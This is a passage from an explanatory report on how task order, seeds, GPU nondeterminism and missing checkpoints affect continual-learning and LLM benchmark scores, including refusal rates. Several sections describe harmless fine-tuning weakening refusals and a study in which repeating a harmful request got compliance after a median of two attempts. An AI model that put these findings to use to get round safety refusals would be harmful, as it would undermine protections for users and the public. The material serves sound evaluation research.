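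Pairing can even make a comparison less precise when there are only three runs, because three differences give less information about the spread than six separate scores. The correlation between the methods then has to exceed about 0.58 for pairing to pay off. The scores that Yang and colleagues printed for N-LoRA and O-LoRA give an example of each outcome:

| | N-LoRA's lead on each order | Average lead | Paired 95% interval | Unpaired 95% interval |
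|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks | 3.8, 2.7, 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 to 4.7 | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| 15 tasks | 1.3, 5.5, 1.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 to 8.6 | −4.4 to 10.0 |

The leads on four tasks and on 15 tasks are almost the same size, but with both methods only the four-task lead is significant. Neither interval accounts for N-LoRA's extra passes over the data, because a significance test deals only with chance.

### Separating order from seed

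Error bars from repeated seeds can be small and still leave out the effect of task order. In *The Art of Not Forgetting*, Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026) trained their language model, CMP, on 15 collections of text in turn. With three seeds, its forgetting was 0.235, 0.235 and 0.251 bits per byte, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. On a subset of five collections, forgetting ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 across three of the 120 possible orders, 13 times the spread across seeds.

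One of those figures, the forgetting of 0.2353 for the first order of five collections, looks like a copying error because it exactly matches the value for one of the seeds on all 15. The comparison with other methods also uses a single value for each, with 0.15 for CMP and 2.25 for a Transformer with EWC. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but one value doesn't show how much the Transformer's score varies.

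Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, measured both kinds of variation together. Their models predict where road users will go, and learn from four kinds of road layout in turn. The team trained four methods on all 24 orders with three repeats each, 288 runs in total. They then divided the variation in the models' errors on newly learned tasks into parts:

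| Source | All stages | Without the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Task order | 71.3% | 25.6% |
| Method | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Order affecting methods differently | 11.3% | 20.2% |
| Repeated training | 16.0% | 52.0% |

Nearly all of the order effect in the first column came from which task the models trained on first. One layout, an urban merge, had 5,378 training examples, at most a tenth as many as any other layout. Models that started with it had an average error of 21.5 meters after the first stage, compared with 1 to 3 meters for models that started elsewhere. With the first stage excluded, repeated training accounted for twice as much variation as task order did.

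Readers can therefore easily mistake training variance for an order effect. Two of the 24 orders differed only in their last two tasks but produced exactly opposite rankings of the four methods. Li and colleagues traced both rankings to errors on the first task, which was the same in both orders. The later tasks can't have affected those errors, so the reversal came from chance differences between runs.

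The number of runs a comparison needs also depends on the measure. For error on newly learned tasks, the best method led the second-best by more than one standard deviation in only 4 of the 24 task orders. For final error, it did so in 17, and the best method in all 17 was SyReM, which combines replay with a limit on how much errors on old tasks may grow. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold, because with three runs per method, a lead must be about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level.

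How should someone with a fixed number of runs divide them? For O random orders with S seeds each, the variance of the average score is

(order variance) / O + (training variance) / (O × S)

Suppose that the standard deviation is 4 points between orders and 1.5 between seeds, and there is enough compute for nine runs. Nine orders with one seed each give an average with a standard error of 1.4 points. Three orders with three seeds each give 2.4, and one order with nine seeds gives 4.0. Adding orders therefore improves the estimate of the average more than adding seeds, but some orders must be repeated with different seeds to separate order variation from seed variation. Li and colleagues also recommend putting each task first equally often.

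### All 90 orders of a small problem

Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, studied how much a few random orders can miss. They trained models on six image classes, two at a time, which allows 6! / (2!)³ = 90 sequences. They ran all 90 for a range of methods on two datasets. Their main example is Hide-Prompt, a method that learns prompts for a pretrained network. Its best and worst sequences differ by up to 20 points. For other methods, the difference ranges from 0.3 to 39 points.

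These sequences vary in which classes share a task as well as in task order, with 15 ways to pair the classes and six orders for each pairing. Training variance also widens the range. With one run per sequence and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds, 90 runs would typically span about seven points even if order had no effect.

Lai and colleagues propose a procedure called EDGE, which replaces three random sequences with an easy one, a hard one and a random one. It works as follows:

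1. A language encoder turns each class name into a list of numbers, and comparing these lists gives a similarity score for every pair of classes.
2. For the hard sequence, EDGE puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task. It then orders the tasks so that each differs as much as possible from the one before.
3. For the easy sequence, it spreads similar classes over different tasks and puts similar tasks next to each other.

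The reasoning is that a large change between consecutive tasks requires large changes to the weights, which causes more forgetting. In the 90-sequence experiments, most methods scored higher when consecutive tasks were more similar. The next table compares the lowest and highest accuracies found with each approach.

| Method and dataset | All 90 sequences | Three random | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
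| RanPAC, CIFAR-100 | 98.5 to 98.8 | 98.7 to 98.8 | 98.7 to 98.8 |
| L2P, CIFAR-100 | 71.8 to 92.5 | 83.8 to 87.3 | 72.8 to 92.0 |
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | 12.5 to 39.0 | 26.2 to 27.5 | 12.5 to 28.2 |
| MEMO, CIFAR-100 | 21.8 to 56.7 | 36.5 to 51.2 | 35.7 to 56.7 |
| CODA-Prompt, ImageNet-R | 18.7 to 57.8 | 39.0 to 43.9 | 21.9 to 45.5 |

EDGE usually comes closer to the true extremes, but its hard sequence for MEMO scored 14 points higher than the worst one. EDGE is also safer for estimating the range than for estimating the average or the standard deviation. Even if it found the best and worst of 90 normally distributed scores, the standard deviation of its three results, calculated with the formula Lai and colleagues use, would be about twice the true one.

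### Does estimating an average take 20,000 orders?

Lai and colleagues also argue that sampling task orders at random is impractical. They calculate that, for 100 classes split into ten tasks, it would take about 20,000 random orders to estimate a method's average accuracy to within 10 points with 95% confidence. If that were true, nearly every published average in continual learning would rest on too few orders to be reliable.

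Their formula for the number of orders, L, is approximately

L ≥ ln(2M / δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the permitted error (0.1), δ is the permitted chance of failure (0.05) and M is the number of possible orders. M is in the formula because the proof divides the permitted chance of failure among all M orders. That would make sense for someone estimating M different averages and wanting all of them to be right at once. Here there is only one average to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives

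L ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.02 ≈ 185

whether there are 90 possible orders or 10⁹². Even with M included, the 20,000 is too high. Lai and colleagues count about 10⁹² orders, which would give roughly 10,800. The larger figure comes from an approximation that treats different arrangements of the classes within a task as different orders.

The figure of 185 is very conservative because it covers any method whose accuracy lies between 0 and 100%. If a method's scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 5 points across orders, the average of three random orders will be within 10 points of the true average more than 99.9% of the time. Getting within one point 95% of the time would take about 96 orders.

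Lai and colleagues then calculate that including the best and worst orders reduces the number of orders needed to about 50, if the scores of those two differ by 10 points. But in that case every order scores within 10 points of the average, so a single order is enough.

A few random orders give a poor picture of the extremes. Three random orders have only a 14% chance of including one from the worst 5%, and it takes 59 to raise that chance to 95%. This matters when nobody can control the order in which new data arrives. On CIFAR-100, the lowest score from three random orders was 26.2 for the method EWC and 24.2 for the method DER, but over all 90 orders it was 12.5 for EWC and 16.8 for DER. Someone using the three orders to choose the method with the better worst case would have wrongly picked EWC.

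### Small tests of reasoning models

For language models, testing can cause as much variation as training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each on math problems, changing only the seed for sampling the answers. Scores on one of the tests, AIME'24, varied by up to 15 points between seeds. That test has 30 questions, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 points.

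The text calls the 15 points a standard deviation, which can't be right. The standard deviation of a score on 30 separately sampled answers is at most 9.1 points, which occurs when the model has a 50% chance on every question. The 15 points must be the distance between high and low scores.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then took models that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning and tested each one ten times on AIME'24. All the models in this table started from R1-Distill-1.5B.

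| | Average | Standard deviation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 | 4.8 | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 6.6 | 8.3 |

When each model is tested ten times, a gain has to be about five or six points to be significant. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but none of the three models comes close to that here. DeepScaleR's gain is significant, and it was almost as large on the next year's questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for STILL-3, although its 6.0-point gain passes an ordinary significance test. STILL-3 gained at most 1.7 points on the five other benchmarks, so its AIME'24 result may well be luck.

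These repeated tests measure only sampling variance. They use one trained model per method, so they don't show whether training DeepScaleR again would produce another model that scores 37. Asking the same 30 questions ten times also doesn't show how a model would do on different questions.

The same model's score on AIME'24 also differed by up to eight points across five computing clusters with different hardware. With ten tests on each cluster, chance alone would typically produce a range of about four points, so hardware probably explains only part of the difference.

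Repeating a test helps only if the answers are new. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, asked models each question 16 times with the same fixed seed. In 37 of 48 cases, the smallest model's score never changed after the first answer, so in those cases the other 15 answers added nothing. When they let the software pick a new seed for each of 64 answers, two identical tests differed by at most 1.4 points. Scores changed more, by up to 3.9 points, when they used another version of the AIME questions with diagrams described differently or left out.

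### Training twice with the same seed

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same model. In *From Acting to Learning*, Yan, Jie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to do household tasks in a text simulation, comparing ways of choosing which recorded actions to train on. They retrained four of the models with the same seed, the same data in the same order and the same physical GPU. All four ended up with different weights. The table gives success rates on 64 tasks. The "predictable" models were trained on actions to which the original model already gave a high probability.

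| Source of the actions | Choice of actions | First training | Second training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | Random | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| First collection | Predictable | 34.4% | 29.7% |
| Second collection | Random | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| Second collection | Predictable | 4.7% | 3.1% |

The largest change, 4.7 points, is three tasks out of 64, and it reversed a ranking. In the first collection, predictable actions beat random ones by 3.1 points the first time and lost by 1.6 the second time. The likely cause is rounding during training. A GPU runs thousands of calculations at once, and the order in which it adds their results can change from run to run, which slightly changes the rounding. Every later training step builds on that difference. The test probably didn't cause the reversal, because the models always chose their most likely answer, and retesting two saved models gave exactly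 the original success rates.

A seed controls only part of the variation between training runs, so a reader who runs the published code with the published seed can get a different score even if nobody made a mistake. This also limits how much pairing runs by seed can reduce noise in a comparison. Safety scores can have the same problem, because a refusal rate is also usually measured on a single trained model.

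The main result in Yan and colleagues' paper is based on many more runs. They used eight seeds to compare random selection with selecting actions whose effect on the weights resembled that of 40 example actions. Selecting by similarity led by 8.3 points in the first collection and 6.0 in the second, and was ahead for every seed in both. If the two methods were equally good, eight wins or eight losses out of eight would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Yan and colleagues trained two models per seed for each method, but they averaged each pair to get eight results instead of 16, because models with the same seed aren't independent.

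They then tested the same models, without retraining, on 128 new tasks. Selection's lead fell from 8.3 to 5.0 points in the first collection and rose from 6.0 to 9.1 in the second. Selection was still ahead for every seed when the two collections were averaged, so the ranking was more stable than the size of the lead.

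## What is hidden when intermediate checkpoints are missing?

Repeating a training run shows how much the final score varies, but seeing how the score changed during training requires intermediate checkpoints. An outsider who has only the final model can fill in only the last column of the score table. That is enough to calculate average final accuracy, but calculating backward transfer or forgetting requires earlier columns.

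### A refusal rate that drops and recovers

Suppose a developer trains a language model to refuse harmful requests, then trains it on programming, and finally applies reinforcement learning. After each stage, the developer tests the model on the same 1,000 harmful requests.

| | After alignment | After programming | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 96% | 71% | 95% |

The middle score shows that the model lost about a quarter of its refusals and then regained most of them. Someone with only the first and last scores would see a one-point drop and conclude that refusal had survived. After the programming stage, the model answered at least 250 requests that it used to refuse. At the end it answered only 50, so there must be at least 200 requests that it refused, then answered, then refused again.

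If the last stage restored the refusals, a developer who shortens or skips it could end up with a model that has a 71% refusal rate. The drop also suggests that customers could lower the final model's refusal rate by fine-tuning it on their own code. The final model may be more robust than the first, but somebody would have to test that.

The usual formulas miss the drop even when all three scores are available. Backward transfer is 95 − 96 = −1, and forgetting is 1, because neither formula uses the lowest score. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) propose average minimum accuracy, which takes the lowest score on each earlier task since the model learned it and averages these scores over the tasks. Here it would be 71.

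The drop to 71% could also be what Hou and colleagues call "spurious forgetting", a recoverable loss that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Someone with the middle checkpoint could check for this by training it on a few refusal examples and seeing how fast the refusals return. A refusal rate of 71% also doesn't mean that 29% of the answers are harmful, because an answer can be safe without being a refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that models tested after each pass of fine-tuning on a set of general instructions complied with requests more often than they gave harmful answers.

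### Which stage caused the change?

Ettinger and colleagues released OLMo 3 with its checkpoints, and they reported scores for each stage of post-training. The table shows four cases. The Instruct models answer directly, and the Think model reasons before answering.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
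| Safety, 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| MATH, 7B Think | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| PopQA, 32B Instruct | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

From the first column to the last, the two Instruct models' safety scores fell by similar amounts, 1.9 and 2.6 points. But the smaller model's score fell during reinforcement learning and the larger model's during preference training, so a developer would have to change a different stage in each to prevent the loss. These are small differences from one training run per model. Ettinger and colleagues' estimates of sampling variance don't cover the safety score, so chance may explain some of the pattern.

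The 7B model's first and last MATH scores show a gain of 0.7 points, but the model lost 2.0 points before gaining 2.7. This dip is too large to be sampling variance, because repeated tests of one model have a standard deviation of only about 0.25 points, and each 7B score is already an average of three tests. On PopQA, the 32B model gained 4.8 points and then lost 3.5.

The 32B Think model's safety score changed more, rising from 68.8 to 83.6 when the team extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps. The team left this out of its summary of what the extra training changed, though it included a five-point drop in chat quality. The training prompts covered math, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety. Testing checkpoints between the two versions could show whether the score rose steadily or jumped, which would help explain the increase.

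Scores for each stage show when a change happened, but not why. To find the cause, a researcher has to return to the checkpoint before the change and repeat the stage with one thing altered. Having that checkpoint saves a lot of compute. For the 32B Think model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, so without a saved base model, each experiment would have to start by repeating those 47 days of training.

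### Checkpoints chosen for their scores

Developers don't always keep the last checkpoint of a run. For the supervised stage of the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues trained at several learning rates, picked the best candidates by their benchmark scores, and then tried them on informal questions. They ended up using a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates. The next stage starts from this average, which was not a checkpoint of any training run.

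Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score can make a model seem to forget during the next stage, because luck tends to inflate the highest of many scores. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. If the next stage changes nothing and the developer tests only its last checkpoint, the model will seem to have lost about 1.9 points on average. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new questions before the next stage would remove this error.

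Sometimes the checkpoints really differ. If the refusal rate swings between 90% and 96% during the last part of training, it makes sense to release the checkpoint at 96%, and the published score is correct for that model. But someone who repeats the training and stops at the same step may get a model with a 90% refusal rate. An outsider can't tell from the released model whether 96% was typical of the run or its peak.

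### Counting answers that flip

When developers publish a model from before and after some training, outsiders can at least compare the two. Harmon and colleagues did this with 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, counting lost and gained answers separately. These are the pairs they compared:

| Earlier model | Later model | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General base model | After more pretraining on code or math | Low to moderate | Low |
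| Base model | After instruction tuning | Low to moderate | Moderate, mainly in math |
| Base model | After reasoning training | Mostly low, but large in "culture" | Large in math and logic |
| Instruction-tuned model | After reasoning training on little data | Low | Low |
| Instruction-tuned model | After reasoning training on much data | Mixed | Mixed |

The "culture" category is narrow. It consists of two tests, one about sports and one about recommending films.

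To correct for guessing, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the k options. For every lucky guess there are then k − 1 unlucky ones, so a model with accuracy a got (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. They estimate the share that flips from right to wrong by chance as

[(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

and subtract it from the observed share. In their example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of the answers flip from right to wrong. The formula gives (0.2 / 3) × 0.3 = 2%, which leaves 8% forgotten. The paper prints "about 6%", which doesn't follow from its formula.

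The correction is probably too small in most cases. It assumes that lucky guesses turn into wrong answers only at the model's overall error rate. But if the model had to guess the first time, it will often have to guess again, and a fresh guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. Take a model that scores 80% and neither learns nor forgets anything between tests. Under the same assumptions about guessing, it knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the other 26.7%. If it guesses afresh in the second test, 26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 5% of the answers flip from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, so the model seems to have forgotten 3.7% of the answers. Testing an unchanged model twice would measure these chance flips directly. The error exaggerates forgetting, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the models forgot little.

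The study's way of counting forgetting can't explain why it found less than continual-learning papers do, because counting individual answers finds more forgetting than comparing averages. For the 7B Qwen2.5-Coder, the averages show little forgetting, while the individual answers show a moderate amount.

A likelier reason is that continual-learning papers tend to train on one narrow task after another, while commercial and open developers mix many kinds of data. Harmon and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on a narrow set of data, forgot a lot, while the OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mix, forgot less.

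The prompt also affects how much a model appears to have forgotten. When Harmon and colleagues asked the code models questions in a chat format, the models often put their answers inside computer code and seemed to have forgotten a great deal. They seemed to have forgotten far less when the prompt included a few solved examples. Some of the forgetting reported in other papers may likewise be a failure to answer in the expected form.

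The comparison could also make forgetting look rarer than it is, for two reasons. Developers usually check a model before they release it, so the runs with the worst forgetting may never have become public. Harmon and colleagues also tested only the base and final models in each pair. If a model lost some knowledge during supervised fine-tuning and regained it during reinforcement learning, their results would not show the loss.

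The study also provides little evidence about refusal. Its safety category consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, law and truthfulness, and Harmon and colleagues excluded this category from every comparison with a base model.

### What open releases allow

Outsiders have EvoLM's models and the training data for every stage, but Qi and colleagues deliberately studied only the final checkpoint of each run. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards zero over a run, and models tend to improve as it falls. A checkpoint from the middle of a run can therefore score worse than a model whose training was planned to end there. To avoid this problem, Qi and colleagues trained a separate model for each length of training they wanted to compare. A dip in the middle of a stage also calls for caution, because part of it may disappear as the learning rate falls.

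The separate runs revealed peaks in performance that the longest run alone would have hidden. During supervised fine-tuning, math scores rose until about eight passes over the data, but scores on other kinds of reasoning were highest after two to four. During reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a single answer was highest after 8 to 16 passes, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell sharply after four. Someone with only the model trained for 32 passes couldn't know that a model trained for fewer passes had solved a wider range of problems.

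The EvoLM models don't show whether a second run would follow the same path. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied this for pretraining in *PolyPythias*, a collection with ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 154 checkpoints per run. Most runs followed similar paths, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in training error and unusual final accuracy. Someone who had only one of those two runs might take the spikes for a normal part of training.

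The models' individual answers varied more than their average scores. On two science tests, models that differed only in their seeds ended with an agreement of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the flips that Harmon and colleagues counted may therefore be due to training variance, and a second run of the same post-training might lose different answers. The variance between two post-training runs should be smaller, because both would start from the same base model. PolyPythias can't settle this, since its models are small and have had no post-training.

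For larger models, outsiders can use OLMo 3 or the release described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which both include checkpoints from every major stage. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) traces refusals of questions about culture through the stages of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The model refused more questions at the later stages, while the accuracy of its remaining answers didn't fall. However, because of the added refusals, the accuracy figures don't all cover the same questions.

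Researchers can also make their own checkpoints. *SafeEvo* (2026) trained the Llama-3-8B base model to refuse harmful requests and looked for the parts of the network responsible for refusing. These parts changed gradually from one checkpoint to the next, so two checkpoints with the same refusal rate may refuse in different ways internally. But the search could find more than one such set in a single checkpoint, so some of the apparent change may come from the search method.

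### Drops that end-of-stage tests miss

Checkpoints from the end of each stage can still miss a temporary drop in accuracy. De Lange and colleagues tested image classifiers after every update to the weights. Accuracy on old tasks often fell sharply just after a new task began and partly recovered before it ended. They named this the stability gap, and suggested that nobody had noticed it because researchers normally test only at the end of each task.

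In one experiment, a network learned 100 classes of images in 20 tasks while replaying stored examples. Its average final accuracy was 32.9%, with about 72% on the newest task and an average of about 31% on the older ones. But the lowest accuracies it reached on each of the older tasks averaged 0.5%, so its accuracy on almost every one had dropped to nearly zero at some point. These drops may have come at different times, so the network didn't necessarily fail on all the older tasks at once.

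More replay doesn't prevent the drop in performance. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, found a severe drop even when the network trained on all the old data together with the new. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar drop in small networks trained to balance a pole. The physical situation was the same in every task, but each new task scrambled the numbers describing it differently, and the networks kept practicing all the earlier tasks. With 50 seeds for each of four algorithms, average performance on old tasks dropped sharply after at least one change of task, then recovered partly or fully.

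Averaging the weights of the two saved checkpoints on either side of a missing one does not reliably reconstruct it. Pusch and colleagues tested models along the straight line between saved checkpoints. For two of the four algorithms, these models did almost as well on the first task as the saved ones, although performance had dropped sharply during the actual training. The weights had evidently left that line, so averaging would have hidden the drop.

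None of these three studies tested refusal in language models. If the same brief drop happens there, mixing safety examples into every batch wouldn't guarantee that refusal stays high throughout a stage. The drop would do no harm if the developer releases only the model from the end of the stage. It could be dangerous if the system keeps learning while people use it, or if the developer stops a stage early.

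### Why developers withhold checkpoints

With closed models, outsiders can usually test only the released version. Even when a model's weights are public, the checkpoint that post-training started from may not be. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no public base model, so nobody outside the company can measure what its post-training changed. Developers can study their own models in more detail. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect a model's ability to reason without writing the steps down and its ability to control what the written steps show. Outsiders couldn't repeat this on OpenAI's models without internal checkpoints, though OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes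 a pilot that brings in four outside organizations to assess its systems.

Storage is the weakest reason for withholding checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes, so a thousand checkpoints would need about 64 terabytes. That is a lot for a university group, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announced the release of thousands of checkpoints from models of up to this size. Saving only the final checkpoint from each of the three post-training stages would take less than 200 gigabytes.

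Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) describes defenses against people who try to extract a model's capabilities through its answers. A company that guards its answers this closely is unlikely to publish weights. A series of checkpoints would reveal more than the final weights, because competitors could see what each stage added, or take the model from before post-training and post-train it themselves.

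The safety risk of releasing an intermediate checkpoint depends on what is already public. The checkpoint may be almost as capable as the final model but refuse far fewer harmful requests, like the one at 71% in the example. If the final weights are public, releasing the checkpoint too adds less risk, since people can already fine-tune the final model, which may weaken its refusals. Ettinger and colleagues released a 32B Think checkpoint with a safety score of 64.8, well below the latest version's 83.6. For a closed frontier model, publishing any capable checkpoint would let people run it without the company's monitoring, and the company could not take it back.

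Secrecy and safety are good reasons to withhold weights but much weaker reasons to withhold scores. A developer could test the checkpoint from each stage internally and publish its refusal rate. Outsiders would have to trust the numbers, but they would at least know if the rate dropped to 71%.

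## How much do safety scores change when the same fine-tuning is repeated?

Even if a developer published a refusal rate for every stage, the rates would usually come from a single training run, and a second run could give different ones. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this variation for fine-tuning on harmless data.

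The experiments used two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and two general collections of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each collection had 14,624 examples and no questions about safety. Each run trained LoRA weights for five epochs (passes over the data), with a checkpoint saved after each epoch, and every run was repeated with five seeds. Each checkpoint was then given the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 kinds of harm, including insults, terrorism and unqualified medical advice. A judge model decided whether each answer gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score is the share of answers that did.

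Harmfulness rose substantially for both models on both datasets, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama models trained with the same recipe scored 0.73 and 0.82, a difference of about 40 harmful answers.

Some of this nine-point range comes from the test, because the models' answers were partly random. With 440 requests and scores near 0.78, this randomness gives each score a standard deviation of at most two points, so the scores from five tests of one model would typically span less than five points. Training probably accounts for much of the rest. But Fraser and colleagues chose this example as the most extreme of 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so most of the others varied less.

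Even so, the example shows how easily an ineffective mitigation could seem to work. A range of nine points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four. With that much variation, a mitigation that did nothing would appear to lower harmfulness by at least five points in nearly one in five comparisons between single runs.

### Did the models have any safety training to lose?

Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned. However, their footnotes link to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and the instruction-tuned versions of both models have "Instruct" in their names. If the links are right, the starting models were only pretrained and had never learned to refuse. Some of the rise in harmfulness could then come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

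In a control experiment, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness ended up much lower than after training on the original answers, and on the Dolly questions it fell slightly below the starting score after one epoch. They conclude that the new content causes the damage, not the mechanics of fine-tuning, such as LoRA or storing the weights at lower precision. That is reasonable, but a pretrained model's own answers would often be rambling, and training on them wouldn't teach it to be more helpful. The control therefore doesn't settle whether the original answers made the model forget to refuse or taught it to answer.

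The variation between seeds is real in either case. There is also good evidence that harmless fine-tuning weakens models that do have safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested two such models before and after one epoch:

| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
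| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also found a substantial increase after one epoch on Dolly, in instruction-tuned models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

### Do more epochs make the damage worse?

Fraser and colleagues cite two papers that disagree about whether more epochs of fine-tuning make a model more harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reports slightly less harmfulness after five epochs on Alpaca than after one, and suggests that overfitting made the model worse at answering any request, including harmful ones. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that harmfulness generally rose with more epochs. A third paper, *Do as I do (Safely)*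 (2024), found that harmfulness stayed about level with more epochs on harmless data.

A small decrease in the safety score in a single run isn't enough to show that the fine-tuning reduces safety. If the scores of separately trained models have a standard deviation of two points, two single runs of the same recipe will differ by three points or more over a quarter of the time. Comparing two checkpoints from the same run removes some of this noise, but the change between them might be different in another run.

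The papers may also disagree because their set-ups differed. Lyu and colleagues' main experiments used school math problems and a learning rate five times the one used for Alpaca, and *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* found that higher learning rates generally did more damage. More epochs could be harmful in one set-up and make no difference in another. With only one run per setting, nobody can tell whether the results differ because of the set-up or by chance.

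In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, average harmfulness over five seeds either kept rising after the first epoch or stayed at its raised level. This is better evidence, but it covers only one learning rate and two small models that may not have had safety training. To settle the question, researchers would need to run several seeds for each number of epochs, on more than one dataset and at more than one learning rate, and use the same safety test throughout.

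### Asking one model again

Scores also vary without any retraining. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave each of four released models with 7 to 12 billion parameters the same 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

Depending on the model, the label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests, with an average of 24.9%. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average fell to 11.4%, so on average at most 11.4% of requests received both an outright refusal and full compliance.

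These percentages also depend on how many times the models answered, since every extra answer is another chance for the label to change. When the models answered five times at a single temperature, the label changed on 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and on 13% to 24% at temperature 1. The unstable requests tended to be borderline. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable.

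Changes on individual requests mostly cancel out in the overall refusal rate. Suppose a model decides at random on a quarter of the 876 requests and always gives the same kind of answer to the rest. Its overall refusal rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. A single test can therefore measure the overall rate well but poorly predict how the model will respond to a particular request. This matters if an attacker can keep repeating a request. Larsen calculated that, among the 454 combinations of model and request that produced any compliance, the median number of attempts needed to get compliance was two.

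Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the randomness from a model's answers. At that setting, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of the requests, probably because of rounding differences on the GPU. Fraser and colleagues attribute all the variation in their temperature-0 scores to the training seed, but some of it may have come from randomness during testing.

Fine-tuning can also change the sampling variance. When Fraser and colleagues tested individual models five times each, the scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the starting ones. Repeated tests of the starting model may therefore understate the noise in scores after fine-tuning.

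### Why repeated tests can't replace retraining

Testing one trained model k times gives an average score with the variance

training variance + (sampling variance) / k

while testing m separately trained models once each gives

(training variance + sampling variance) / m

If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs and 1.5 points between tests of the same model, testing one model five times estimates the recipe's average score with a standard error of 3.1 points. Testing five models once each reduces the standard error to 1.5 points. The repeated tests of one model would look more precise because their scores would be close together, but they would all share whatever was unusual about that model. Training variance can be large in practice. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that on a benchmark unrelated to safety, it was about twice as large as the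 uncertainty from having only 1,000 questions.

Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SHARD* that they repeated tests instead of retraining. In their method, a model rewrites a sensitive request to bring out a legitimate purpose, revises its original answer to match, and is then trained on the revised answers. They report that this makes most models more helpful without making them less safe. They used one training seed because retraining all seven models several times would have taken too much compute. As a proxy for repeated training, they had two of the trained models answer 50 prompts five times each and asked a judge to compare the answers with the original model's.

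| | Average share judged more helpful | Range over five tests | Judged equally harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 85.7% to 95.9% | 98.4% |
| Phi-4 | 70.7% | 66.0% to 75.5% | 100% |

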